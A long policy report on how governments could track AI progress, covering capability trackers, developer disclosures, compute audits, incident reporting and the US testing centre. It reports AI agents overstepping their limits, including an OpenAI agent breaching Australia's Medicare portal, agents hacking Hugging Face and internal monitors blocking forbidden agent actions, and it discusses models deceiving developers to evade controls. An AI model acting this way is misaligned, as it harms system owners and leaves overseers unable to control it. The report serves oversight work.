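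Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, published a forecast on 14 January 2026. The longest time horizon was then about five hours, and the long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 by the end of the year. Because progress seemed to have sped up, Cotra predicted 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March, after the release of Opus 4.6, Cotra considered the forecast much too low. In November, METR reported a horizon of a working week, or about 40 hours, which was closer to the upper end of Cotra's range than to the middle.

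In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), the writer Benjamin Todd checked a larger set of AI forecasts, covering 18 months, and found that nearly everyone had expected too little. The largest errors came from the public and from superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July.

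Todd, who had been more bullish than most, predicted that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. They reached 94% by September. If a legislator had relied on that prediction and made a duty apply once models scored 50%, expecting to have until at least 2027 to hire inspectors, the duty would have started before the inspectors were in place.

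Even so, a threshold based on measured capability is safer than one based on a date, because the duty starts sooner if progress is faster than expected. In that case, a law that schedules stricter duties for January 2028 would impose them too late. A compute threshold has the same problem if officials set it several years ahead using a forecast of training efficiency.

Regulators should be cautious about correcting forecasts upwards by a fixed amount. Todd's 18 months were a period of rapid progress, and many of the predictions failed for the same reason. If progress slowed, forecasters who had learned to expect more could overestimate it. Regulators would do better to prepare for a wide range of outcomes and update the forecast after each major release.

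Surveys about distant milestones are less helpful. In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming this happens this century, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047, according to *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published that June.

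Nobody can check those answers yet. The predicted dates may be too late, as most of the forecasts Todd checked were, but they do not conflict with rapid progress in software or mathematics, because a single occupation in which models lagged would delay the milestone. The date is also of little use to a regulator, because models could become dangerous at hacking or biology long before they were better than the best accountants and judges. In a survey designed for regulation, respondents would predict when a model will first pass a particular test, and researchers could check the answers within a year or two.

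### Whether a regulator could rely on private trackers

Both trackers publish their methods in detail, which let outsiders find the weaknesses in METR's. This openness helps a regulator that may have to defend its decisions in court. But neither organisation has promised to provide a public service. METR warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In mid-2026 it had not published a horizon for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Grok 4.3. An evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, and METR publishes a result only once it is confident in the estimate and the model is public.

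The ECI can also miss the most capable new models. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its benchmark scores are between 10% and 90%. A very capable model might score above 90% on nearly every benchmark, and Epoch AI would then have to wait for results on harder tests before including it.

Funding is the easiest weakness to fix. METR, a nonprofit that asks for donations, estimated in its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) that it would need about $5 million in 2026 for each main area of work. That would be a small expense for a national government, and a contract could require the tracker to cover every major release by a deadline. Government funding would make METR partly dependent on the government, though critics worry less about this than they would about dependence on AI companies. Epoch AI calls the ECI an independent product, but the research behind it was a joint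 project with Google DeepMind, whose models appear in the index.

Access is harder to fix. METR sometimes tests models before release, such as OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, but only when the developer agrees. In METR's study of Anthropic, Anthropic decided what to redact, though METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. A government contract would not remove the need for the developer's consent, because a government can't give a private tracker access to models it has no power to inspect itself.

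Trackers also change their methods, and have to when tests become too easy. When METR moved to its larger collection of tasks in January 2026, it recalculated the horizons of only 14 of 33 models, partly because some old models were no longer available. The new estimates were mostly within the margins of error of the old ones. In March it corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its results. Epoch AI fits all its scores together, so adding benchmarks can change the scores of old models.

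Such corrections are normal in research, but they are awkward when a law depends on the index. A company's model might cross a threshold in February and fall back below it in March because the index was corrected. To avoid this, a law could name the version of the index that applies and require the tracker to run the old and new versions side by side before switching.

Trackers can also disagree. Much of the contrast Lewis drew between the straight line of the ECI and the curve of time horizons comes from the charts' scales, because steady exponential growth is also a straight line on METR's usual logarithmic chart. A more important disagreement is about whether progress has sped up. Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, but not on a fourth, WeirdML. Models cannot use outside tools in WeirdML, a setting that developers have not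 recently emphasised in training. The test also had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, too little to rule out an acceleration.

Anthropic's safety policy already has a threshold based on speed, which is met when AI progress is twice as fast as the highest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research, and AI is plausibly the cause. METR estimated that progress on Anthropic's own benchmark index had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, but it had no decisive evidence of why, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's report that Anthropic had already crossed it. If the threshold were law, the company and the regulator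 could argue for months over whether 1.9 was close enough to 2.

Disputes like this matter less if a private index only prompts officials to review a rule. For example, a law could require officials to reconsider a compute threshold whenever, since the last review, the best ECI score had risen by 14 points or the best time horizon had doubled three times. At the recent pace, either would happen about once a year. If the index was wrong, officials would hold an unnecessary review, but no company would face a new duty because of the mistake.

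## What developers disclose and what incidents reveal

Private trackers test finished models, which shows little about how companies build the next ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* also says that public benchmarks cannot show how much AI is speeding up AI development. That evidence is in developers' records. Developers are also often the first to know when a model has done something harmful.

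### Anthropic's three measures

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic published three measurements of its own operations and invited other developers to adopt its methods. Jack Clark, who co-wrote the 2021 proposal for government monitoring, set the direction of the work, according to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (9bow, 2026).

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index measures how much of the company's AI research its model, Claude, carries out. A language model grades the work on a scale that Epoch AI developed. At level 3 Claude collaborates with people, at level 4 it leads, and at level 5 it works without them. KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reported that Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from 1% in March. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90% of the work, and none of it reached level 5. For outsiders to trust these figures, all companies would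 need to use a common method, and a third party or another company's model would need to check the grading.

The index does not measure how much faster research is going. If the 26% of work that Claude leads took no time and everything else continued at the old pace, research would go 1 / (1 − 0.26), or about 1.35, times as fast. According to Globaia, METR estimated after its study inside Anthropic that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, at least on well-specified tasks, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the speedup. If both sets of figures are roughly right, much of the gain probably comes from work that people and Claude do together, and a government that tracked only the 26% would underestimate AI's effect.

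For the second measure, oversight, Anthropic reports what share of AI agents' actions its software monitors cover, how quickly reviews happen and how often cases are escalated. In August, about 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time, and the monitors screened every action before it took effect. They blocked about 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. People reviewed about 50 cases a week.

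A low rate of blocked actions could mean that agents seldom misbehave or that the monitors miss a lot. 9bow notes that outsiders would need to know how often the monitors catch known misbehaviour and to attack the system themselves. Suppose independent testers planted 100 forbidden actions and the monitors stopped 60. If every block in August was justified and real misbehaviour was as easy to spot as the planted kind, agents would have attempted about 35,000 forbidden actions, of which about 14,000 would have succeeded.

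Anthropic also classified the compute it used for AI research between 13 and 20 July. About 6% went to safety work, and the share was 12% for research that AI led. These figures are conservative, because Anthropic counted work that improved both safety and capability as capability. But one week is a short sample, and a single large training run could change the result. The company describes compute as "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). That is true of the total, since whoever owns the chips can count them, but to verify the 6%, an outsider would need the category definitions and permission to reclassify a random sample of jobs.

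### Pretraining loss as a shared yardstick

On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, disclosed a different kind of internal figure and proposed that all developers use it. In pretraining, a model learns to predict each token of a text from the tokens before it. Testers can then give it text it has not seen and record the probability, *p*, that it assigned to each correct token. Pretraining loss is the average of the negative logarithms:

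loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

If a model gives one correct token a probability of 50% and the next 25%, its loss is (0.69 + 1.39) / 2, or 1.04. Raising *e* to that power gives a perplexity of 2.8, the same uncertainty as a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. OpenAI publishes the logarithm of perplexity, which is the loss.

OpenAI measures its models' loss on a fixed set of its own source code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026). Recent models are below 0.8. Soon after OpenAI switched to a model at about 0.76, solutions to long-open mathematical problems appeared one after another in a single Slack thread. Pachocki expects further major new abilities between 0.70 and 0.68 but does not know which ones.

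*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found, using data on 13 models, that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.70 would take less than five months at the new rate, compared with more than two and a half years at the old one.

The size of the change is open to doubt. OpenAI acknowledges that it has little unseen text to test on, and the researcher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this unlikely but mentions a related concern, which is that GPT-4o divides text into tokens differently from GPT-4. If a model splits the same text into fewer, longer tokens, each one is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises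 even if the model understands the text just as well.

Pachocki proposes "common limits" based on loss and other measurements. No developer would train a model past the first limit until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a stated milestone, such as a successor to today's practice of reading a model's written reasoning. Developers would then agree on the next limit. Pachocki argues that models quickly reach the top score on ordinary benchmarks, whereas loss has been a consistent measure for years and has reliably signalled new abilities. Pachocki considers the proposal urgent because AI research could see a burst of discoveries like the one in mathematics as soon as 2027, and safety research would probably not keep up.

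Pachocki also concedes several weaknesses of loss as a measure. Companies test on different data, so their numbers are not comparable. Nobody can tell from a loss of 0.76 what a model can do, and the figure leaves out what the model gains from reasoning at length. Nobody knows how low loss can go either, and near the lowest possible value, a tiny improvement might represent a large advance.

### Anthropic's reply

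Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, responded on 4 December by publishing the company's own loss curve. Outsiders can compare the slopes of the two companies' curves, but not the values, because each company tests on its own code. Kaplan agrees that loss is useful, for example to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but objects to using it as a limit.

One drawback is that loss does not register gains from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives examples, with scores on AECI, a capability index that Anthropic uses:

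| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, meaning it predicted text better, but it scored 12 points lower on capability. Three versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140. Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A regulator who tracked only loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models.

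Companies can also change the measured loss by changing how they train the model or format the test. Under a limit, they would want loss to look higher than it is. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It assigns a probability of zero to any token containing Z, and because the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, its loss is infinite. An auditor would spot that trick, but detecting subtler ones might require reading the training code and training the model further to reveal what it can do. Some cases would be disputes about definitions. For example, a company might have good reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once, which would change what its loss means.

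Kaplan's remaining objection is that a loss limit would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Anthropic also warns that companies could use the delay to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues share this worry, because someone could steal the unused methods, or a company could apply them all at once when the limit rose. They still support a loss limit, since even a temporary delay gives people more time, and they think a third party could easily build a shared test set. They would want a neutral body to judge disputes, but Pachocki's proposal does not name one. However, they also think it plausible that today's pretrained models are already good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher.

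Kaplan would combine measures of general capability, of models' ability to evade monitoring, and of how much AI speeds up AI research, rather than rely on loss. Anthropic intends to share data on these with OpenAI and others. Combined measures would be harder to game than one number, but also harder to apply, as the dispute over Anthropic's own speed threshold suggests. Loss could still, like a private index, prompt officials to review their thresholds, for instance if a company's loss curve on a fixed set of text suddenly bent. This more modest use avoids most of the objections to loss.

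### Audited reports of compute use

Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean work at the AI Futures Project, which published the *AI 2027* scenario. They would have companies report regularly how they use their computing power and let an outside auditor check the figures. The scheme in Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, has four steps:

1. The company logs every job on its chips, including how many chip-hours it used and who started it. For research jobs it keeps the code and data, along with links to any agents or other jobs they launched.
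2. It converts hours on different chips into a common unit, such as hours on an Nvidia H100. People and AI then sort the jobs into those that improve capabilities and those that do not, and the company estimates how much of its computing power sat idle.
3. It publishes the breakdown, perhaps every two weeks, with its methods, an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly selected projects that it did not count as capabilities work.
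4. An independent auditor verifies the report.

In one invented example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capabilities research and another 2% to serve customers whose conversations it then uses for training. Other research takes 4% of its total compute, or 6% of its research compute, so anyone comparing companies needs to know which total each company's percentage is based on.

Larsen and Dean want companies to move many of the resources they use to build stronger models into serving customers and safety research. They roughly estimate that capping the share used to build stronger models at 15% from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year. Even without a cap, the reports could be useful because they would show officials whether a company was increasing that share.

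The hard part is deciding what counts as capabilities work. Larsen and Dean include any computing that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer. That covers experiments on algorithms and data, training stronger models, and running existing ones to support this work. They admit they cannot define the category precisely. For instance, a project to stop a model from inventing facts makes it both safer and more useful. Counting such projects as capabilities work, as Anthropic does, closes an obvious loophole but makes a company that does a lot of this research look less interested in safety than it is.

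The random selection gives auditors some protection against mislabelling. Projects that use more compute are more likely to be selected. If a disguised capabilities project took 10% of the compute outside the capabilities category, a sample of 30 would include it about 96% of the time. If it took 1%, the chance would be 26%. The auditor would still have to recognise the project from its description.

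Larsen and Dean acknowledge that the basic method would not withstand companies trying to cheat, but they think additional checks could limit the error to about 6% even under strong pressure. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that appears to be at the 15% cap could be using 21%, which is 40% more than the cap allows. An error of that size would matter less for tracking a trend, provided it stayed about the same from one report to the next.

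A company could exploit some of the worst loopholes without lying outright. It could have another firm do capabilities work on chips outside its own records, or gradually loosen its definition of safety research. Auditors also could not read the conversations of customers whose data the company has promised not to keep. Larsen and Dean would first put the reports in the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires, and later in financial disclosures, where false statements bring greater liability. They published the scheme quickly and say they are not very confident in any single detail.

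### What developers must report after an incident

Measures of research and computing show what companies are building, while incidents can show what models do in ordinary use, including things no tester thought to look for. California and the EU both require developers to report some incidents.

SB 53 requires frontier developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Stealing a model's weights, tampering with them, or losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured. The definition also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion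 in damage. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls counts if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

The reports are not public records. From 2027 the office will publish an annual summary without company names, which may help lawmakers follow the overall number of incidents but will not let outsiders check any one company's record.

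The EU's definition is wider. Under the AI Act, the provider of a model with systemic risk must report serious incidents to the EU AI Office, and where appropriate to national authorities, "without undue delay". The EU's voluntary code of practice for these providers sets deadlines for the first report, which run from when the company learns that its model was involved:

| What happened | Deadline |
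|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, such as theft of the model's weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The company then sends updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that.

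These deadlines do little if the developer does not notice the incident. Post-deployment monitoring means watching what a model does, and what people do with it, after its release. Developers can search the records of their own services for signs of misuse. The EU's code also suggests collecting user complaints and checking public forums and known malware for traces of a model. When an open-weight model runs on someone else's computers, these outside traces may be the developer's only evidence.

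### OpenAI's cases and the Medicare breach

OpenAI has gone beyond these requirements in one respect. KSL reported that on 16 September 2026 the company promised to publish regular reports on unexpected or unauthorised behaviour by its AI, and released the first six. Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) reported that it had published 19 cases by 16 October, most of them from May or June.

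In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that nobody told the government until September. The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

If OpenAI discovered the breach in June, a 15-day rule would have required it to report by mid-July. But SB 53 would probably not have required a report, because the effects were minor. A similar breach in the EU might have counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, which must be reported within five days. Any report would have gone to officials in Sacramento or Brussels, not Canberra. Neither law generally requires a developer to inform a foreign government whose systems its agents have entered.

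Australia could still investigate, because the owner of a breached system has its own access logs. This makes incidents with an outside victim easier to verify than incidents confined to a developer's own network. When no outsider is harmed, the public usually has to trust the company's word that an incident happened and that its description is fair.

### What incident counts can show about a trend

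A single incident can prove that a model is able to do something outside a laboratory. The Medicare breach shows that an agent could get into a real government portal, and would show this even if OpenAI had published no other cases. Like success on a test, such an incident is evidence of a minimum level of ability.

Incident counts are much weaker evidence of whether misbehaviour is rising or falling. OpenAI's published total rose from six to 19 in a month, but most of the incidents had happened months before. The cases seem to show misbehaviour tripling in the autumn when sorted by publication date, but falling after June when sorted by date of occurrence. Neither trend is reliable, because OpenAI decides which cases to publish and may still have been investigating more recent ones.

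Incident counts are also small enough for chance to matter. Suppose a company has 12 incidents in one quarter and seven in the next. Even if the underlying rate had not changed, 19 incidents would split at least that unevenly about 36% of the time. An official who relaxed a rule because of that drop could easily be responding to chance.

Even a large and complete count of incidents would need to be compared with the number of actions agents took. If a company's agents took five times as many actions as the year before and caused twice as many incidents, the rate per action would have fallen by 60%, though the public would have suffered twice as much harm. Anthropic's oversight figures are useful because they include both the blocked actions and the total. Better monitoring can also raise the count without any change in how agents behave, so a regulator that punished companies for a rising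 count would discourage them from monitoring.

A law could make incident counts more useful by fixing the definition of an incident and requiring companies to report when each one happened, when they found it and how many actions the agents took. Officials would then have comparable counts over several years. Until they have those counts, incidents are more useful for deciding which dangers to test for than for measuring how quickly AI is improving.

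### Evaluators inside the company

Most of this evidence is produced by the companies best placed to distort it. Anthropic plans to place evaluators from several independent organisations inside the company, with access to internal processes, systems and data comparable to that of its own risk teams. They would check its safety practices, report incidents and monitor figures such as the three it published in September. Apollo Research recommended this arrangement after OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

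METR's study, which ran from August to October, gives some idea of what outsiders can learn this way. METR saw internal data and the scores of unreleased models, and interviewed staff. This access let it rule out faster growth in training compute as the cause of Anthropic's acceleration, which it could hardly have done from public information. Interviews alone would have been poor evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which examined an earlier Anthropic risk report, cites the organisation's own research on how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers from staff surveys.

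METR remained uncertain even with access. Globaia reports that METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's progress had sped up by a factor of 1.3 or 3 instead of 2. Causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025. According to METR, much of the evidence that Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations, and Anthropic's own researchers were also unsure how to interpret it. Readers of the published version therefore have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

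*Measuring AI R&D Automation* suggests that companies may have to share some sensitive figures only with governments or outside auditors, much as Casper and colleagues proposed for other documents. A government that saw the full evidence could give a second opinion without helping competitors.

A company that invites evaluators in can also ask them to leave, so they may hesitate to criticise it. Using several organisations reduces the risk that one becomes too close to the company, but all of them would still need its consent. A legal right of access would protect them better. The evaluators' terms of access should also specify whom they may tell about an incident, and how soon. An evaluator at OpenAI who learned of the Medicare breach in June could have warned the Australian government only if those terms allowed it.

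## The United States: a testing centre with little money and no public reports

The federal testing centre in the United States also needs developers' consent to examine their models, because it has no legal right to do so. By May 2026 it had voluntary agreements with five leading developers and had completed more than 40 evaluations. A month later, the Trump administration reportedly told it to stop publishing its findings.

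### From safety institute to industry contact

The Biden administration created the centre in late 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, part of NIST. Leading AI companies voluntarily agreed to share details of their systems with the institute and follow the administration's testing guidelines, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

In August 2024 the institute announced agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer.

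The institute dropped "safety" from its name when it became CAISI in June 2025. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick made it the industry's main point of contact in the government for testing and research on commercial AI. The centre has since renegotiated the 2024 agreements to reflect the administration's priorities, MeriTalk reported. A small office that is supposed to help companies may find it awkward to criticise their products. But while testing is voluntary, the centre needs companies' cooperation, and the friendlier role may have helped it gain access.

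On 5 May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The agreements, described in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, let the centre test models before release, assess them again afterwards and carry out other research. Developers often supply versions with safeguards reduced or removed. Testers can work in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies can join them through the TRAINS Taskforce.

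Some of the 40 evaluations covered advanced models that were still unreleased in May. The figure counts completed evaluations, not published reports, and does not measure how thorough the evaluations were.

### Executive Order 14409

Less than a month after the new agreements, President Trump gave the leading role in one important kind of testing to other agencies. Executive Order 14409, which he signed on 2 June 2026, deals with AI models' ability to hack. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), provides for a voluntary process:

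1. The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency develop a classified benchmark of cyber ability, and a threshold above which a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building qualifies.
3. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other "trusted partners".
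4. The developer and the government choose those partners together. They get early access so that they can strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure.

The director of the NSA makes the "determination" after consulting the National Cyber Director and other officials. The wording doesn't make clear whether this means setting the threshold, deciding whether a particular model is above it, or both.

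Thirty days is long enough for a careful test, including some work on elicitation, but it is a maximum. According to TNW, the government had earlier planned a mandatory 90-day review, then changed it to a voluntary 30-day one.

The three agencies must consult the Commerce Department, through the director of NIST, but the order does not mention the testing centre. It also covers only cyber ability, so a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would not be a covered frontier model.

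The order resembles trend-tracking regulation, because a model's measured ability determines whether the government asks to see it, and officials can update the benchmark as AI improves. But crossing the threshold creates no legal duty, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model.

The Congressional Research Service warned that the process could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the definition was too narrow or the review was too short. It also noted that the order relies on existing budgets. According to the Brennan Center, the administration has cut the staff of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, one of the three agencies in charge, by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

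Companies had reason to doubt how voluntary the process was. On 12 June, ten days after the order, another part of the Commerce Department used its power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), which the nonprofit filed in a lawsuit over the government's secrecy, says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply and suspended access worldwide. The department had never before used that power to control access to an AI model. A limited group of trusted partners regained access to Mythos 5 first, and the department lifted the restrictions on both models on 30 June. Other developers might well agree to a voluntary review to avoid similar treatment.

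### A framework the public cannot read

The agencies had 60 days to work out the details. On 3 August a White House official announced that they had finished, but did not immediately explain which metrics the government would use or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*). Officials discussed the framework with selected companies the next day. The White House had no plans to publish it (Forlini, 2026, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). An official acknowledged that the framework was unclassified but said that this "doesn’t mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone", according to Protect Democracy.

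Most of what outsiders know comes from people who attended the briefings. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), they said a covered frontier model must be closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define the last two conditions. During the review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its employees' access and log everyone who used the model. Officials encouraged companies to submit models close to their final form. Several parts of the government would take part. It was unclear whether any foreign government could be a trusted partner.

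If that account is right, the definition has two weaknesses. "State-of-the-art" is a relative term, so a model could stop being covered when a better one appeared, even though its hacking ability had not changed. The more serious weakness is that the definition excludes open models. Leading open-weight models are only months behind in cyber ability, so a skill that the government considered worth a 30-day review in a closed model could soon become available to everyone without review. OpenAI and Anthropic had asked the administration to cover highly capable models of both kinds, according to Axios' *AI+ Government*. Both companies mainly sell closed models and would benefit if their open competitors faced the same review, but their argument is sound.

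Campus Technology's *White House Intros Classified Cybersecurity Review for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google saw a draft of the framework and sent joint comments. They wanted to keep comparing versions of a model during development without government interference, and the White House agreed. Smaller companies and outside researchers had no similar opportunity.

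People who disagree about most AI policy objected to the secrecy. In Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026), ARI, which wants stronger federal rules, argued that a rulebook for protecting the public does not work if only technology companies know its contents. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours free markets, feared that a secret process would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than Biden's policies. CBS News reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

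### The lawsuit

Protect Democracy requested the documents under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August and sued four agencies on 1 September. It asked for the text of the framework, the terms of participation, the names of the participants and the government's legal authority for the scheme, but not for the classified benchmark or the threshold. In its complaint, it argues that new models come out so often that the information could be out of date within weeks.

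The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the government then declined to produce the key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. On 30 October it told Protect Democracy that it was withholding all 30 records it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) lists them:

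| What the government withheld | Pages | Grounds it gave |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated 31 July | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and privileged communications |
| A draft executive order from May, which discusses legal authority | 7 | Privileged communications |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and confidential business information |

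The White House official described the framework in August as unclassified, which is hard to reconcile with the claim of national security, because that exemption protects properly classified information. The government may have classified the document later, or may consider parts of it classified. By early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions.

The reason for withholding the messages is easier to understand. The government says the trusted partners come from customer lists that companies supplied in confidence. But it could protect those lists and still publish the criteria for becoming a partner. A hospital or software company that is not a partner cannot tell whether it was rejected or never considered.

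### Money and leadership

The testing centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News. That would pay for about two of METR's main areas of work. The computing for a single test can be cheap, but specialists are expensive. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year including overheads, the budget pays for 40 of them and leaves nothing for computing. Those 40 would have to test models from at least five companies and build new tests.

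The centre has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the administration hired one and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*, reported that nobody gave a reason. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director. The centre therefore had no permanent director during the last weeks of work on the framework, when agencies were negotiating their roles in it.

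OpenAI has asked for more funding for the centre, and so has the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration. The institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* also calls on Congress to authorise the centre's work and protect its mission from political turnover. Such a law would make it harder for an administration to redirect or abolish the centre.

### The halt to public reports

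A week after the executive order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration had told the centre to stop publishing reports on what leading models can do (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push*). The administration has not publicly explained the decision. In November, ABC News reported that the centre was no longer publishing its research.

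The halt may not cover everything, because results from the July test of the Chinese model Kimi K3, which the centre ran with AISI, became public. The administration may have made an exception for Chinese models or for work with allies, or AISI may have been free to publish the results.

One of the first objections came from the president's own party. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, asked the White House in a letter of 26 June to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He supported the NSA's involvement and shared the administration's concern that hostile states might steal AI technology. But he argued that published tests help other researchers, and that the centre's reports on DeepSeek had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

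The reports also let readers check other governments' measurements. For example, readers could compare the centre's and AISI's estimates of how far DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed the frontier. If only one government publishes, readers are more likely to assume its figure is correct.

Officials have good reasons to keep parts of a cyber test secret. Developers could train their models on published tasks, and a detailed account of a successful attack could help criminals. A developer that knew the exact threshold might also adjust a model to score just below it. But officials don't need to hide every result. AISI announced its Zero Energy results without publishing instructions for the attack. The government also can't easily hide the threshold from a developer that takes part, because the company can estimate it after submitting a few models. The public and smaller companies don't have the results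 they would need to make that estimate.

### Closer to the White House

In October 2026 Reuters, citing The Information, reported that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre about six months earlier. By October the centre had also been renamed CAISSI, following an order from President Trump. Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* reported that he had ordered the executive branch to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".

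On 8 November ABC News reported, citing two anonymous former officials, that CAISSI's leaders had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Informal reporting can be harder to oversee than a formal transfer because Congress and the public cannot easily see who is responsible for a decision.

Critics worry that political appointees could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told ABC News that she hoped nonpartisan experts would be in charge. No published evidence shows that anyone has changed a test result, but outsiders would have little chance of noticing a change now that the reports have stopped.

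The administration wants American companies to succeed, which could lead officials to play down a danger. But its treatment of Anthropic has also shown that it is willing to restrict a company's models suddenly, and an official who wanted to justify such a decision might exaggerate a danger. Published methods and results would help protect companies from such exaggeration, and would also help protect the public.

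Defenders of the move also have a reasonable case. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions were made. Whittlestone and Clark had warned in 2021 against a measurement body that never connects with policymakers. If testers discover two days before a release that a model can attack power stations, they need to reach someone who can act. Others told ABC News that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money.

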